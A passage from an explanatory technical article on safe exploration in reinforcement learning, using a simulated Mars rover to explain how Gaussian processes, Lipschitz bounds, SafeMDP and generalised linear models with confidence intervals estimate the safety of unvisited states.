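# Using sensor features to estimate reward and safety in states a reinforcement learning agent has not visited

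## What does it mean to judge a state without visiting it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Trial and error works poorly when a mistake can't be undone, because a robot that drives off a cliff can't use what it learned. But many robots have cameras or laser scanners that collect information about distant places. An agent can use this information to estimate how rewarding and how safe a place is before going there. This is part of *safe exploration*, which means learning about an environment without entering unsafe states.

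### A rover on a grid

Suppose a rover is on an unmapped patch of Mars, which its designers treat as a grid of 25 by 25 square cells. Its camera covers a block of 7 by 7 cells in front of it. A rock worth studying is somewhere on the grid, and so is a crater with walls too steep for the rover to climb back out. The grid and field of view match a simulation in *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (Wachi, Wei and Sui, 2021). The crater comes from *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), which simulated a rover on digital terrain models of the Martian surface. The simulated rover was based on the Mars Science Laboratory, a real rover that can travel 20 metres before new instructions reach it from Earth and has to judge the ground by itself over that distance.

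The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the learner and decision maker the *agent*, and everything outside it the *environment*. A *state* s is a situation the agent can be in, which for the rover is the cell it stands on. An *action* a is something it can do there: stay, or move one cell up, down, left or right. The *transition* f(s, a) is the state that follows. In this example transitions are deterministic, so the rover always arrives where it steers. A *policy* π is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and a *reward function* r(s) gives a number, here between 0 and 1, for how much being in a state is worth. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

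V = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ],

where s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states it passes through and γ, the discount factor, is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. States, actions, transitions and rewards together make up a *Markov decision process*, so named because what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

A separate *safety function*, g(s), measures how safe a state s is, and the state is safe if g(s) is at or above a threshold h. The agent knows neither r nor g in advance. Attaching a large negative reward to the crater would not replace g, because the agent would learn about the penalty only by entering the crater.

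Turchetta and colleagues' rover shows what g and h can be in practice. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the limit at 25 degrees to leave a margin. On cells one metre wide, that makes any climb of more than about 47 centimetres from one cell to the next unsafe. This extends the definition slightly, because safety here is a property of the move rather than the cell. Downhill moves always pass the test, so the rover can enter a crater by safe steps and then have no safe way back up. An agent therefore has to check for a way back as well as for the safety of the next cell.

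### Why trial and error is not enough

Most exploration algorithms steer the agent towards whatever it has tried least. R-MAX, for example, adds a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to every transition the agent does not yet know well, so an unexplored crater gets the same bonus as an unexplored plain. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that the proofs that such algorithms learn efficiently assume *ergodicity*, meaning that from any state, some policy leads to any other, so every mistake can be undone. But a crashed helicopter cannot fly back to where it was, and most physical systems would break long before they had explored much.

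Moldovan and Abbeel also tested what happens when the assumption fails. They simulated a rover on two square kilometres of real Martian terrain for 15,000 steps and measured how much each explorer reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its height map. The ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater and achieved a reduction of 3,214. An explorer restricted to policies with at least a 98% chance of being able to return to its start reached 7,680 because it kept moving. The 98% requirement still limited learning, as an explorer that accepted a 70% chance of return reached 35,975. The rover test covered only one patch of terrain, but the safety constraint also increased the share of squares the agent uncovered in randomly generated grid worlds.

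*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) suggests that a cleverer exploration strategy would not avoid the problem. The paper considers agents guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because an untried course of action might turn out to be the best. The paper proves that, unless some sequence of actions brings near-maximal reward forever, every event either eventually happens to the agent or passes permanently out of its reach. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself. The theorem does not specify when this would happen, and it applies only to agents that rule out none of these environments in advance.

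An agent can also learn from a simulator or from data that others have collected. This removes the risk from training if an accurate simulator or enough data exists, but there may be neither for ground that no machine has driven on.

### Safe at every step, or safe on average

Researchers do not all mean the same thing by a safety constraint. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared seven versions, and for the rover two of them matter most. A *cumulative* constraint gives each step a cost c and limits the expected total:

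E[ c(s₀) + γ c(s₁) + γ² c(s₂) + … ] ≤ ξ.

A *per-step* constraint requires g(sₜ) ≥ h at every time t, with no averaging over steps or over trips.

A policy can meet the cumulative constraint and still break the per-step one. Suppose entering the crater has a cost of 1 and ends the mission, every other step has a cost of 0, and the limit ξ is 0.1. A policy that takes a shortcut through the crater on one trip in twenty loses one rover in twenty, but its expected total cost is at most 0.05, well within the limit.

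The cumulative limit can still give some protection, depending on the value chosen for ξ. If the cost counts unsafe steps without discounting, the probability of ever taking an unsafe step is at most the expected number of them. Setting ξ to 0.1 therefore caps the chance of losing the rover at 10%, but setting it to 1 gives no useful cap, because no probability exceeds 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a suitable choice of cost can enforce a condition on the probability of staying safe throughout a run, though the two formulations are not equivalent.

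Which constraint fits depends on the kind of harm. According to *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), a cumulative constraint suits quantities that add up, such as energy use, while avoiding accidents and damage calls for a constraint at every step. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses planetary exploration and healthcare as its standard cases for per-step constraints. The 2024 survey found that algorithms for cumulative constraints usually reach the required level of safety only once learning has converged, while algorithms for per-step constraints typically aim to keep the agent safe during learning too, giving up some reward to do so. The rover learns during the mission itself, so the per-step constraint is the relevant one.

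### Visited, seen and unseen states

To keep to g(s) ≥ h at every step, the agent has to judge the next cell before it moves there, and it uses the camera to do this. A *feature vector* φ(s) is a list of numbers, derived from sensor readings, that describes a state. For the rover, it might hold a cell's slope, roughness and soil brightness. In one experiment, Wachi, Wei and Sui built it from laser-scanner distances to a goal and to hazards. The *sensor range* ψ(s) is the set of states whose features the agent obtains while standing at s. The agent collects features as states come into range, so it does not have those of the whole map at the start.

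The agent therefore makes two types of observation. *Near-sighted observation* gives it the features of its current state and noisy measurements of that state's reward and safety. Each measurement is the true value, r(s) or g(s), plus a random error that averages zero. For the rover, wheel slip and body tilt could supply the safety measurement. *Far-sighted observation* gives the agent only the features of the other states in range. A camera can show that a distant slope is dark and smooth, but the rover has to be on the slope to measure how far its wheels sink.

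At any moment, then, every state falls into one of three classes:

- *Visited*: the agent has been there and has measured reward and safety.
- *Seen*: the agent has observed the features from a distance and nothing else.
- *Unseen*: the agent does not have even the features.

When the rover sets out, it has visited one of 625 cells and seen at most 49. At least 575 are unseen. As it drives, it sees more cells and visits some of those it has seen. Visiting a cell gives the agent direct evidence about g that it cannot get from a distance, though the measurement is noisy and leaves some uncertainty.

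The sharp division between seen and unseen states is a simplification. Moldovan and Abbeel let their rover measure terrain heights at any distance, with an error whose standard deviation grew from about 2 centimetres at 20 metres to 10 centimetres at 100 metres. Their problem was easier in one respect, because height determined whether the rover could make a move, and their model included the rule connecting the two from the start. The features discussed here are only hints, and the agent has to learn what dark soil or a rough surface means for safety.

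The difference between a place and a description of it is familiar in the field. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview, distinguishes the hidden state of the environment from the observation an agent receives, and adds that researchers often treat the two as the same for simplicity. The rover knows the exact position of a distant cell but has an incomplete description of the ground there.

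### From features to an estimate

The agent learns how features relate to outcomes in the states it has visited, then uses that relation to predict outcomes in states it has seen but not visited.

Suppose slope is the only feature and the safety threshold h is 0.4. The rover has crossed cells with slopes of 5, 10 and 15 degrees and measured safety values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The camera then shows a cell with a slope of 20 degrees. A straight line through the three measurements gives 0.3 for that cell, which is below the threshold, so the rover avoids it. A cell at 12 degrees gets 0.62 and looks acceptable.

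A straight line is only one of infinitely many curves that pass through the same three points. Another drops to zero at 12 degrees and recovers by 15, and the measurements alone cannot rule it out. Estimating unvisited states from visited ones therefore requires an assumption from outside the data. Turchetta and colleagues stated that, without prior knowledge about the safety function, it is impossible to ensure that every visited state is safe. Wachi, Wei and Sui called their problem intractable without assumptions. Turchetta and colleagues assumed that safety changes gradually from place to place, and expressed this through a Gaussian process, a probability model over functions. Wachi, Wei and Sui dropped this assumption because safety can change abruptly from one spot to the next. They instead assumed a generalised linear model, in which a weighted sum of the features determines the outcome.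 Since no estimate can protect a rover whose first position is fatal, both groups also had to assume that the agent starts somewhere known to be safe.

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues also doesn't cover an agent that makes this sort of assumption, because it concerned agents that rule out nothing in advance. An agent with a generalised linear model has ruled out many possible worlds. It can leave some things untried because it believes it can predict their results, but it is at risk if the real world is one it ruled out.

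### Confidence intervals

A single number such as 0.62 is a poor basis for an irreversible decision, because the measurements are noisy and three of them do not determine a line very precisely. Safe exploration methods therefore give each estimate a *confidence interval*, a range computed from data that contains the true value with a stated probability if the model's assumptions hold. Suppose the interval for the 12-degree cell runs from 0.52 to 0.72. Even the lower end is above the 0.4 threshold, so the rover may go. A cell at 17 degrees has an estimate of 0.42, also above the threshold, but its interval might run from 0.22 to 0.62 because it lies beyond the slopes the rover has tried. A rover that uses the lower end of the interval would wait for more data before driving there, even though the estimate alone would permit it.

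The true safety of the cell is a fixed number, and the 95% describes how the method performs over many repetitions. If the rover could repeat its measurements many times with fresh noise and compute a 95% interval each time, at least 95% of those intervals would contain the true safety. This guarantee depends on the assumption being true. If safety plunges at 12 degrees, the interval from 0.52 to 0.72 is wrong and the guarantee doesn't apply.

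An agent also relies on many intervals during a mission, and their risks add up. With a hundred 95% intervals whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one misses the true value is about 99.4%. Not every miss leads to an accident, since the interval may be too pessimistic or the cell may be safe by a wide margin, but guaranteeing safety at every step takes more than 95% confidence in each cell separately. The theorems in both papers therefore bound the probability that the agent *ever* enters an unsafe state. This requires wider intervals, which leave fewer cells that the agent may enter. In their experiments, Turchetta and colleagues used a narrower interval than their theorem prescribes, aiming for safety at each iteration rather than over all iterations jointly.

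The width of an interval also depends on which class the state belongs to. For a seen cell, Wachi, Wei and Sui compute the interval from that cell's features. For an unseen cell, they have to allow for any features it might have, so the interval starts at zero and extends at least as far as the threshold. The agent therefore can neither classify an unseen cell as safe nor rule it out. Outside its safe starting area, the rover must see a cell before it may drive there.

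## How far can an agent generalise from position alone?

A rover without a camera could still estimate the safety of the cell next to it, because if the ground under its wheels is firm, the ground a metre away probably is too. Many safe exploration methods rely on this idea alone. The agent measures safety only in the state it occupies, knows where every other state lies, and assumes that nearby states are about equally safe. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that without some such continuity, data from inside the safe region would provide no information about the states outside it.

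### Gaussian processes

As a probability model over functions, a *Gaussian process* (GP) starts with a wide range of possible safety functions, and each measurement makes some of them less likely. A *kernel* k(s, s′) sets how strongly the safety of one state is related to that of another. A common choice is

k(s, s′) = v · exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where d is the distance between the two states and v is the variance of the safety function before any measurement. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the relation fades with distance.

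Suppose the agent has collected t measurements, which form the list y. For any state s, visited or not, the GP then predicts a normal distribution with this mean and variance:

μₜ(s) = kₜ(s)ᵀ (Kₜ + ω²I)⁻¹ y

σₜ²(s) = k(s, s) − kₜ(s)ᵀ (Kₜ + ω²I)⁻¹ kₜ(s)

Here kₜ(s) lists the kernel values between s and each visited state, Kₜ is the matrix of kernel values among the visited states, ω² is the variance of the measurement noise and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, usually with the most weight on nearby ones. It returns to zero, the mean assumed before any measurements, at states far from all of them. The variance starts at k(s, s) and shrinks as measurements accumulate nearby. It depends on where the agent measured but not on the measured values.

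The confidence interval runs from l(s) = μₜ(s) − √β σₜ(s) to u(s) = μₜ(s) + √β σₜ(s), where β sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose the rover measures a safety of 0.9 in its first cell, with a noise standard deviation of 0.05. The prior standard deviation is 0.5, the length scale is three cells, β = 4 and the safety threshold is h = 0.4. For the next cell, the GP predicts 0.84 with an interval from 0.51 to 1.18. The whole interval is above h, so the rover may enter. Two cells away, the prediction is 0.71, but the lower end of the interval is 0.11, which is below h, so the rover may not enter that cell yet.

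### The Lipschitz rule

A second way to extend a measurement uses a fixed limit on how fast safety can change. A function g is *Lipschitz continuous* with constant L if g(s) and g(s′) never differ by more than L·d(s, s′). If the safety of s′ is at least l(s′), then the safety of s is at least l(s′) − L·d(s, s′). The agent can therefore certify s as safe from s′ when

l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h.

In the example, the interval for the measured cell has a lower limit of 0.79. The table compares the lower limits that the two methods give if safety changes by at most 0.15 per cell.

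| Distance from the measured cell | GP prediction | Lower end of GP interval | Lower limit from the Lipschitz rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cells | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 cell | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 2 cells | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 3 cells | 0.54 | −0.26 | 0.34 |

The Lipschitz rule certifies cells up to (0.79 − 0.4) / 0.15 = 2.6 cells away, while the GP interval certifies only the nearest. If L were 0.3 instead of 0.15, the rule would reach 1.3 cells. The result depends heavily on ℓ and L, neither of which the rover can determine from a single measurement. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) removes the need to supply L by deriving a similar limit from the function's norm, a measure of how rough it is relative to the kernel, so the guarantee depends on that norm instead.

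### SafeMDP

Turchetta and colleagues combined the GP and the Lipschitz rule in an algorithm called SafeMDP. It extends earlier work on optimising an unknown function without trying unsafe inputs. Those methods could test any input they had certified, whereas a rover has to drive to each cell it wants to measure. SafeMDP starts from a set of states known to be safe, and repeats five steps:

1. Compute the GP interval for every state and keep only the part that overlaps with all its earlier intervals. The lower end therefore never falls, and a certified state stays certified.
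2. Certify every state that passes the Lipschitz rule from some state in the previous safe set.
3. Keep only the certified states that the agent can enter in one step from the previous safe set (*reachability*) and from which it can get back to that set through certified states (*returnability*). These form the new safe set.
4. Find the *expanders*, the states in the safe set where a measurement as high as u(s) would certify at least one new state.
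5. Take the shortest safe path to the expander with the widest interval, measure safety there, and update the GP.

The loop ends when no expanders remain or when all their intervals are narrower than a chosen accuracy ε.

The third step is necessary because a state can pass the safety test and still be a bad destination. The Lipschitz rule may certify firm ground beyond a ravine, but the rover cannot reach it without crossing the ravine. Returnability rules out traps such as the crater, which the rover could enter but not leave. The way back must also consist of certified states, or the rover could leave only by taking a risk.

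The fourth step keeps the rover from taking measurements that cannot expand its safe set. With L = 0.15, measuring a cell whose interval ends at 1.0 could certify others up to four cells away as safe. Measuring a cell again would not help if its interval ends at 0.5, because the range would be at most two-thirds of a cell, too short to reach that cell's neighbours.

Turchetta and colleagues proved that, if their assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and finds all the ground it can safely reach, to within the accuracy ε. This takes a finite number of measurements, which is larger if the kernel allows safety to change rapidly. Firm ground beyond the ravine doesn't count as safely reachable, so even a perfect run would leave it unexplored.

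The proof requires very wide intervals. It sets

βₜ = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ),

where B limits how rough the safety function can be and γₜ is the most information that t measurements could provide about it. For t = 100 and δ = 0.05, the factor 300 log³(t/δ) is about 132,000. Even if γₜ were only 1, the interval would extend more than 360 standard deviations to each side, and the rover would hardly ever move. The narrower interval that Turchetta and colleagues used in their experiment came from fixing β at 2, which gives about 1.4 standard deviations. According to the GP, the true value then has about an 8% chance of lying below the lower end. The theorem therefore does not cover the experiment.

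### The test on Martian terrain

The experiment used a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, with a hill in one corner and a crater in another. The slope limit was 25 degrees. The GP modelled ground height with a length scale of 14.5 metres, and the predicted height differences between cells showed which moves were safe. The rover used the GP intervals directly to decide where it could go, and the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders.

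Each algorithm ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. It stayed out of the crater but left some safe ground near the rim unexplored because the GP had too little data there. Turchetta and colleagues also tested the algorithm with parts removed. Without the returnability check, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety check, it crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. Without expanders, it stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

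This is good evidence that the algorithm needs all these parts, but weaker evidence that it would be safe elsewhere. The test covered one area, and Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the kernel's settings to get both safety and useful exploration. They attribute the need for tuning to the map's limited resolution.

Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, show how much these settings can matter. They simulated a GP-guided robot that moved partly at random, as if skidding. Their method, which allowed for the skidding, broke the safety limit in 6.8% of runs, compared with 49.8% for a method that ignored it. They attributed the remaining violations mainly to poorly chosen GP settings. In another experiment, they fitted the length scales to dense terrain samples taken in advance, which a robot on new ground would not have, and the robot became too cautious.

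GPs are also slow, because their computation time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replaced the GP with a weighted average of the measurements within a radius λ of each state. They kept the Lipschitz rule and the checks for reachability and return. The error of their average is at most Lλ plus a noise term that shrinks with more data. The Lλ term never disappears, because the average includes measurements from places where safety may differ slightly.

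On a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, Murali and colleagues' exploration phase took 0.79 seconds and produced no violations, while a GP-based method took 10.73 seconds and produced one. However, they took L = 0.08 from an earlier test on randomly generated grids. Safety on the Martian terrain depended on slope, with a limit of 29 degrees, so using this value meant assuming that slopes near the limit change by less than 4 degrees from one cell to the next. The single run without violations does not show that the whole map meets this condition.

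### Where safety changes abruptly

Position is a poor guide when safety changes sharply over a short distance. Wachi, Wei and Sui give the example of driving, where the safety of a stretch of road depends on whether another vehicle or a pedestrian is there. The space beside a pedestrian may be safe to drive through, but safety measurements taken there would not detect the person a metre away.

The Lipschitz rule can fail at a ledge. Suppose safety runs from 0 to 1 and drops from 0.9 in the last cell before the ledge to 0 in the cell beyond it. An L of 0.15 is then too small. A rover using it would certify the cell beyond the ledge as safe, with a lower limit of 0.64 on its safety, and drive over the ledge.

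The correct L is at least 0.9. To certify a neighbour, a cell would need a lower end of at least h + L = 1.3, which is impossible on this scale. The rover would be safe but could never leave its starting area. Since L applies to the whole map, a single ledge anywhere has this effect, even if the rest of the ground is flat.

The GP has the same weakness. In the earlier example, its interval for the next cell started at 0.51, and it would have started there with or without a ledge in between. The variance depends only on the distance to past measurements, so the rover gets no warning that the ground ahead is different. A shorter length scale would make the rover more cautious near the ledge, but it would add the same caution on flat ground.

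### Safety that changes over time

A place can also become unsafe after the agent has certified it as safe. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018) considered a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole, where sunlight moves across the ground. Their kernel relates measurements by time as well as distance, so older ones count for less. The Lipschitz rule also subtracts an allowance Lₜ for each time step since the measurement. With Lₜ = 0.05, the neighbouring cell in the table would drop from 0.64 to 0.44 after four steps and to 0.39 after five, when it would no longer count as safe.

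SafeMDP requires a way back to the previous safe set, but that set may be in darkness by the time the rover gets there. The rover instead needs a move to somewhere that will be safe at the next step. Since it can't know the next safe set in advance, Wachi, Kajino and Munawar restrict it to cells that pass the Lipschitz rule with the extra time allowance included.

Wachi, Kajino and Munawar tested their method on 100 randomly generated grids. It had no failures, while a version that ignored time failed on 36. In a simulation of a square kilometre of the Moon, it took no unsafe actions, while the version that ignored time took 17. The method was very cautious, identifying only 24% of the safe states. The lunar test also suited its assumptions, because the 200 time steps came from five images with a gradual transition between them, so the light never changed suddenly. Wachi and colleagues explicitly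 excluded cliffs, rocks and hazards that appear between one step and the next.

Moving objects cause a related problem. Shinde and colleagues simulated a robot arm that had to push containers aside without tipping them too far. Once a container moves, earlier measurements no longer match the positions where the arm took them. They gave the GP the arm's position relative to each container, which keeps old measurements useful as long as the container behaves the same way elsewhere on the table. In 55 trials, the more cautious of their two settings produced no violations and reached the goal 76% of the time. A GP can take sensor features as input in the same way.

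### Ground that a camera cannot judge

Position-based methods remain useful where sensors that work at a distance cannot measure the relevant property. Cameras cannot show how soft the ground is beneath its surface, and this limitation contributed to the Spirit rover getting stuck on Mars. A legged robot can measure softness only where it steps. It does this through *proprioception*, the sensing of its own body, because the forces on its legs depend on how the ground gives way.

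Jiang, Liu and Qian (2025), in *Safe Active Navigation and Exploration for Planetary Environments Using Proprioceptive Measurements*, therefore returned to the assumption that nearby ground is similar. They argue that soil usually changes gradually because neighbouring patches formed in similar ways and have borne similar loads. Their method, SAEGT, uses a GP over position to predict *traversability*, a score of how well the robot can cross the ground. It extends the safe region with the Lipschitz rule and finds expanders as SafeMDP does. It then picks the expander with the widest interval from those closest to the goal. A controller steers the robot there, treating all ground outside the safe region as an obstacle.

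In two simulated scenarios, the robot found its way around weak ground to a goal on the other side, taking 210 iterations in one and 461 in the other. The safe region grew quickly at first, slowly along the edges of the weak ground, and quickly again once the robot was past it.

These runs show that the method can work with measurements from underfoot alone, but they are a limited test of safety. Jiang and colleagues describe their setting of β = 3 as a 99.7% interval, which would require three standard deviations, but their formula uses √β, or about 1.7 standard deviations, which gives roughly 92%. SAEGT also has no separate check that the robot can return. The simulated robot was a point on a grid that received traversability scores directly, so the runs do not show how accurately a real leg would measure soft ground.

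## How do sensor features turn past measurements into an estimate for a new state?

Estimates based on position fail at a ledge, but a camera can show it. An agent with a camera can compare places by how they look instead of how far apart they are. Wachi and colleagues point out that many robots already have the information to do this; the Mars rover Perseverance, for example, carries more than ten cameras. SPO-LF (safe policy optimization with local features), the algorithm they tested on the 25 by 25 grid, uses such information to estimate reward and safety, with a confidence interval for each estimate.

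### The model

SPO-LF uses a *generalised linear model* (GLM) for each of the two unknown functions:

r(s) = μ_r(φ(s)ᵀθ_r)

g(s) = μ_g(φ(s)ᵀθ_g)

The expression φ(s)ᵀθ gives a state a score by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding the results. The agent has to learn two lists of weights, θ_r for reward and θ_g for safety. The *link function* μ converts the score into a reward or a safety value. The designer chooses μ in advance, and it must be strictly increasing, so a state with a higher safety score is always safer.

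With the linear link, μ(z) = z, the score is the safety value. Since safety runs from 0 to 1, this link makes sense only if the scores stay in that range. The logistic link, μ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0 and 1. It turns a score of −4 into a safety of 0.02, a score of 0 into 0.5 and a score of 4 into 0.98. Wachi and colleagues used the linear link on their grid and the logistic link in a second simulation, where safety changed steeply near hazards.

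Suppose the rover's camera gives two features for each cell, its flatness and the brightness of its soil. A cell with φ = (0.8, 0) is flat and dark, and one with φ = (0, 0.6) is steep and bright. If both weights are 0.6, the linear link gives these cells safety values of 0.48 and 0.36.

A cell whose features are all zero gets a score of zero whatever the weights are. A designer can change this baseline by adding a feature that always equals 1, whose weight is learned from the data and becomes the score when all other features are zero. Wachi and colleagues added such a feature to the laser-scanner readings in their second simulation. Their theory requires the length of every feature vector, ‖φ‖ (the square root of the sum of the squared features), to be at most 1. A vector that contains a constant 1 would have to be scaled down to meet this limit.

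### Fitting the weights

Every visit gives the agent a feature vector φ_τ and a noisy measurement y_τ, where τ numbers the visits. *Maximum-likelihood estimation* picks the weights that make the measurements most probable. For a GLM, this means solving

Σ (y_τ − μ(φ_τᵀθ)) φ_τ = 0,

where the sum runs over all visits. The bracket is the gap between what the agent measured and what the weights predict. The equation contains one condition for each feature: the gaps, multiplied by that feature, have to cancel out. The agent solves it once with the safety measurements to get θ_g and once with the reward measurements to get θ_r.

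Wachi and colleagues print the true values r(s) and g(s) where y_τ stands here. This must be a slip, because the agent never observes the true values. The correct form appears in the work from which they took their confidence interval, by Li, Lu and Zhou (2017), in *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits*. (A bandit problem is one in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and observes only the payoff of the option it chose.)

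Suppose the rover has made 25 visits to flat, dark ground with φ = (0.8, 0), where measured safety averaged 0.48, and 25 visits to steep, bright ground with φ = (0, 0.6), where it averaged 0.36. With a linear link, the flatness condition reduces to 0.8θ₁ = 0.48 and the brightness condition to 0.6θ₂ = 0.36, so both weights are 0.6.

The camera now shows a cell with φ = (0.6, 0.6), which is fairly flat and bright. Its estimated safety is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72. The rover has never been on ground that is both flat and bright, and the estimate is higher than the average for either kind of ground it has visited. The estimate relies on the assumption that the contributions of flatness and brightness can be added together.

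The equation has a single solution only if the features vary enough across visits. A rover that had driven only on flat, dark ground would have recorded a brightness of zero at every visit, so any value of θ₂ would fit its data equally well.

With a linear link, the agent can calculate the weights directly. Other links generally need a method such as Newton's, which starts from a guess and corrects it repeatedly. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in *Generalized Linear Bandits*, note that each correction uses all past data, so the time and memory needed grow with the number of visits. They replaced the maximum-likelihood estimate with one that uses each measurement once and then discards it. The time and memory needed for their update depend on the number of features but not on how long the agent has been running.

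### The design matrix and the half-width

How much the agent can trust an estimate depends on which features it has met before. The *design matrix* keeps a record of them:

W = Σ φ_τ φ_τᵀ

With two features, W is a 2 × 2 matrix. Each diagonal entry is the sum of one feature's squared values over all visits, and the other two entries are each the sum of the two features' products. The visits to flat ground contribute 25 × 0.8² = 16, and the visits to bright ground contribute 25 × 0.6² = 9. The products are zero because no visited cell was both flat and bright, so W = diag(16, 9).

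The confidence interval for a seen state is

μ(φᵀθ̃) ± β √(φᵀW⁻¹φ),

where θ̃ stands for the estimated weights and W⁻¹ is the inverse of W. The multiplier β is the same for all states:

β = (3Lσ/ξ) √log(3/δ)

Here σ describes the size of the measurement noise, δ is the accepted probability that the interval misses the true value, and log is the natural logarithm. L is an upper limit on the link function's slope, and ξ is its smallest slope over the possible scores. A linear link has a slope of 1 everywhere, so L and ξ are both 1. With σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.61.

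For the flat, bright cell, φᵀW⁻¹φ = 0.36/16 + 0.36/9 = 0.0625. The square root is 0.25, so the half-width is 0.61 × 0.25 ≈ 0.15 and the interval runs from 0.57 to 0.87. If the safety threshold h is 0.3, the whole interval lies above it, so the agent can certify the cell as safe, though it still needs a safe route there and back.

The square root comes from how measurement noise carries over into the estimate. A single measurement has a standard deviation of σ = 0.1, so the average of 25 has a standard deviation of 0.1/5 = 0.02. Dividing by the feature values gives standard deviations of 0.02/0.8 = 0.025 for the flatness weight and 0.02/0.6 = 0.033 for the brightness weight. The estimate for the new cell multiplies each weight by 0.6, which reduces these errors to 0.015 and 0.02. Independent errors combine as the root of the sum of their squares, so the estimate of 0.72 has a standard deviation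 of 0.025, which equals σ√(φᵀW⁻¹φ).

The half-width of 0.15 is therefore about six standard deviations, although two would be enough for 95% confidence if the noise were normally distributed. Part of the excess comes from allowing for any noise whose large errors are no more common than those of a normal distribution. Most of the rest comes from a term in Li and colleagues' proof that accounts for the curvature of the link function. A linear link has no curvature, and without that term the proof would give a half-width of about 0.07. The proof also assumes the visits were fixed in advance, which is not strictly true of a rover that chooses its own route.

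### Direction, not distance

The rover would be much less certain if it had visited steep, bright ground only once. W would then be diag(16, 0.36), and φᵀW⁻¹φ would rise to 0.36/16 + 0.36/0.36 = 1.02. A single noisy visit could also change the estimated weight, but holding the estimate at 0.72 shows what happens to the interval:

| Visits to flat, dark ground | Visits to steep, bright ground | Half-width | Lower end | Certified at h = 0.3? |
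|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0.15 | 0.57 | Yes |
| 25 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.11 | No |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.11 | No |
| 25 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.36 | Yes |

Another 975 visits to flat, dark ground make almost no difference, because they provide no information about the effect of brightness. Two more visits to bright ground are enough to certify the cell.

The half-width thus depends on how well past data cover the relevant direction of feature space, not on the distance between the new cell and the visited ones. A flat, bright cell on the far side of the grid gets the same interval as an equally flat, bright cell next to the rover. A rover that drives a kilometre over uniform dark soil learns about that kind of ground and stays uncertain about every other kind.

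A Gaussian process with the same two features as input and the kernel described earlier would instead be unsure about the flat, bright cell, because no visited cell resembles it. The GLM can certify a combination of features that the agent has never seen, as long as the agent has learned the effect of each feature separately. This lets it generalise widely from few measurements, but it is also a risk, because brightness might indicate firm rock on a slope and loose sand on the flat, which a weighted sum of the two features cannot represent.

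### The cost of a steep link

The linear link is easier to handle than a logistic link, which has a slope of at most 1/4 and becomes nearly flat at very high and very low scores. The smallest slope ξ of a logistic link can therefore be tiny, which can make β large because β contains 1/ξ.

How tiny depends on the length of the weight vector, ‖θ_g‖. Feature vectors have a length of at most 1, so scores can only range from −‖θ_g‖ to ‖θ_g‖, and separating very safe ground from very dangerous ground requires a long weight vector. The table still uses σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

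| Length of θ_g | Safety values the model can produce | Smallest slope ξ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.105 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.018 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.0025 | 62 |

Suppose the rover repeatedly measures the same kind of ground, with a feature vector of length 1, until the half-width for that ground falls to 0.2. This takes ten visits with the linear link, but about 1,850 with a logistic link and weights of length 3. The agent also doesn't know the true weights, so it can't calculate ξ and has to assume an upper limit on their length.

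A curved link brings a second requirement. The interval holds only if the smallest eigenvalue of W, which measures how well the data cover the least-covered direction, is at least

512 σ²M²ξ⁻⁴ (d² + log(1/δ)),

where d is the number of features and M is a limit on the second derivative of the link function. For a linear link M is zero, and it is enough that W has an inverse. For a logistic link with two features and weights of length 3, the formula calls for tens of millions of visits. That number is what the proof needs and does not show how much data the method needs in practice. But an agent with less data cannot rely on the proof.

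Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, found a way to make the interval narrower. They studied yes-or-no outcomes, where the logistic link gives the probability of a yes. Li and colleagues' formula treats every visit as if it took place where the link is flattest. Jun and colleagues instead weight each visit by the actual slope there:

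H = Σ μ′(φ_τᵀθ) φ_τ φ_τᵀ

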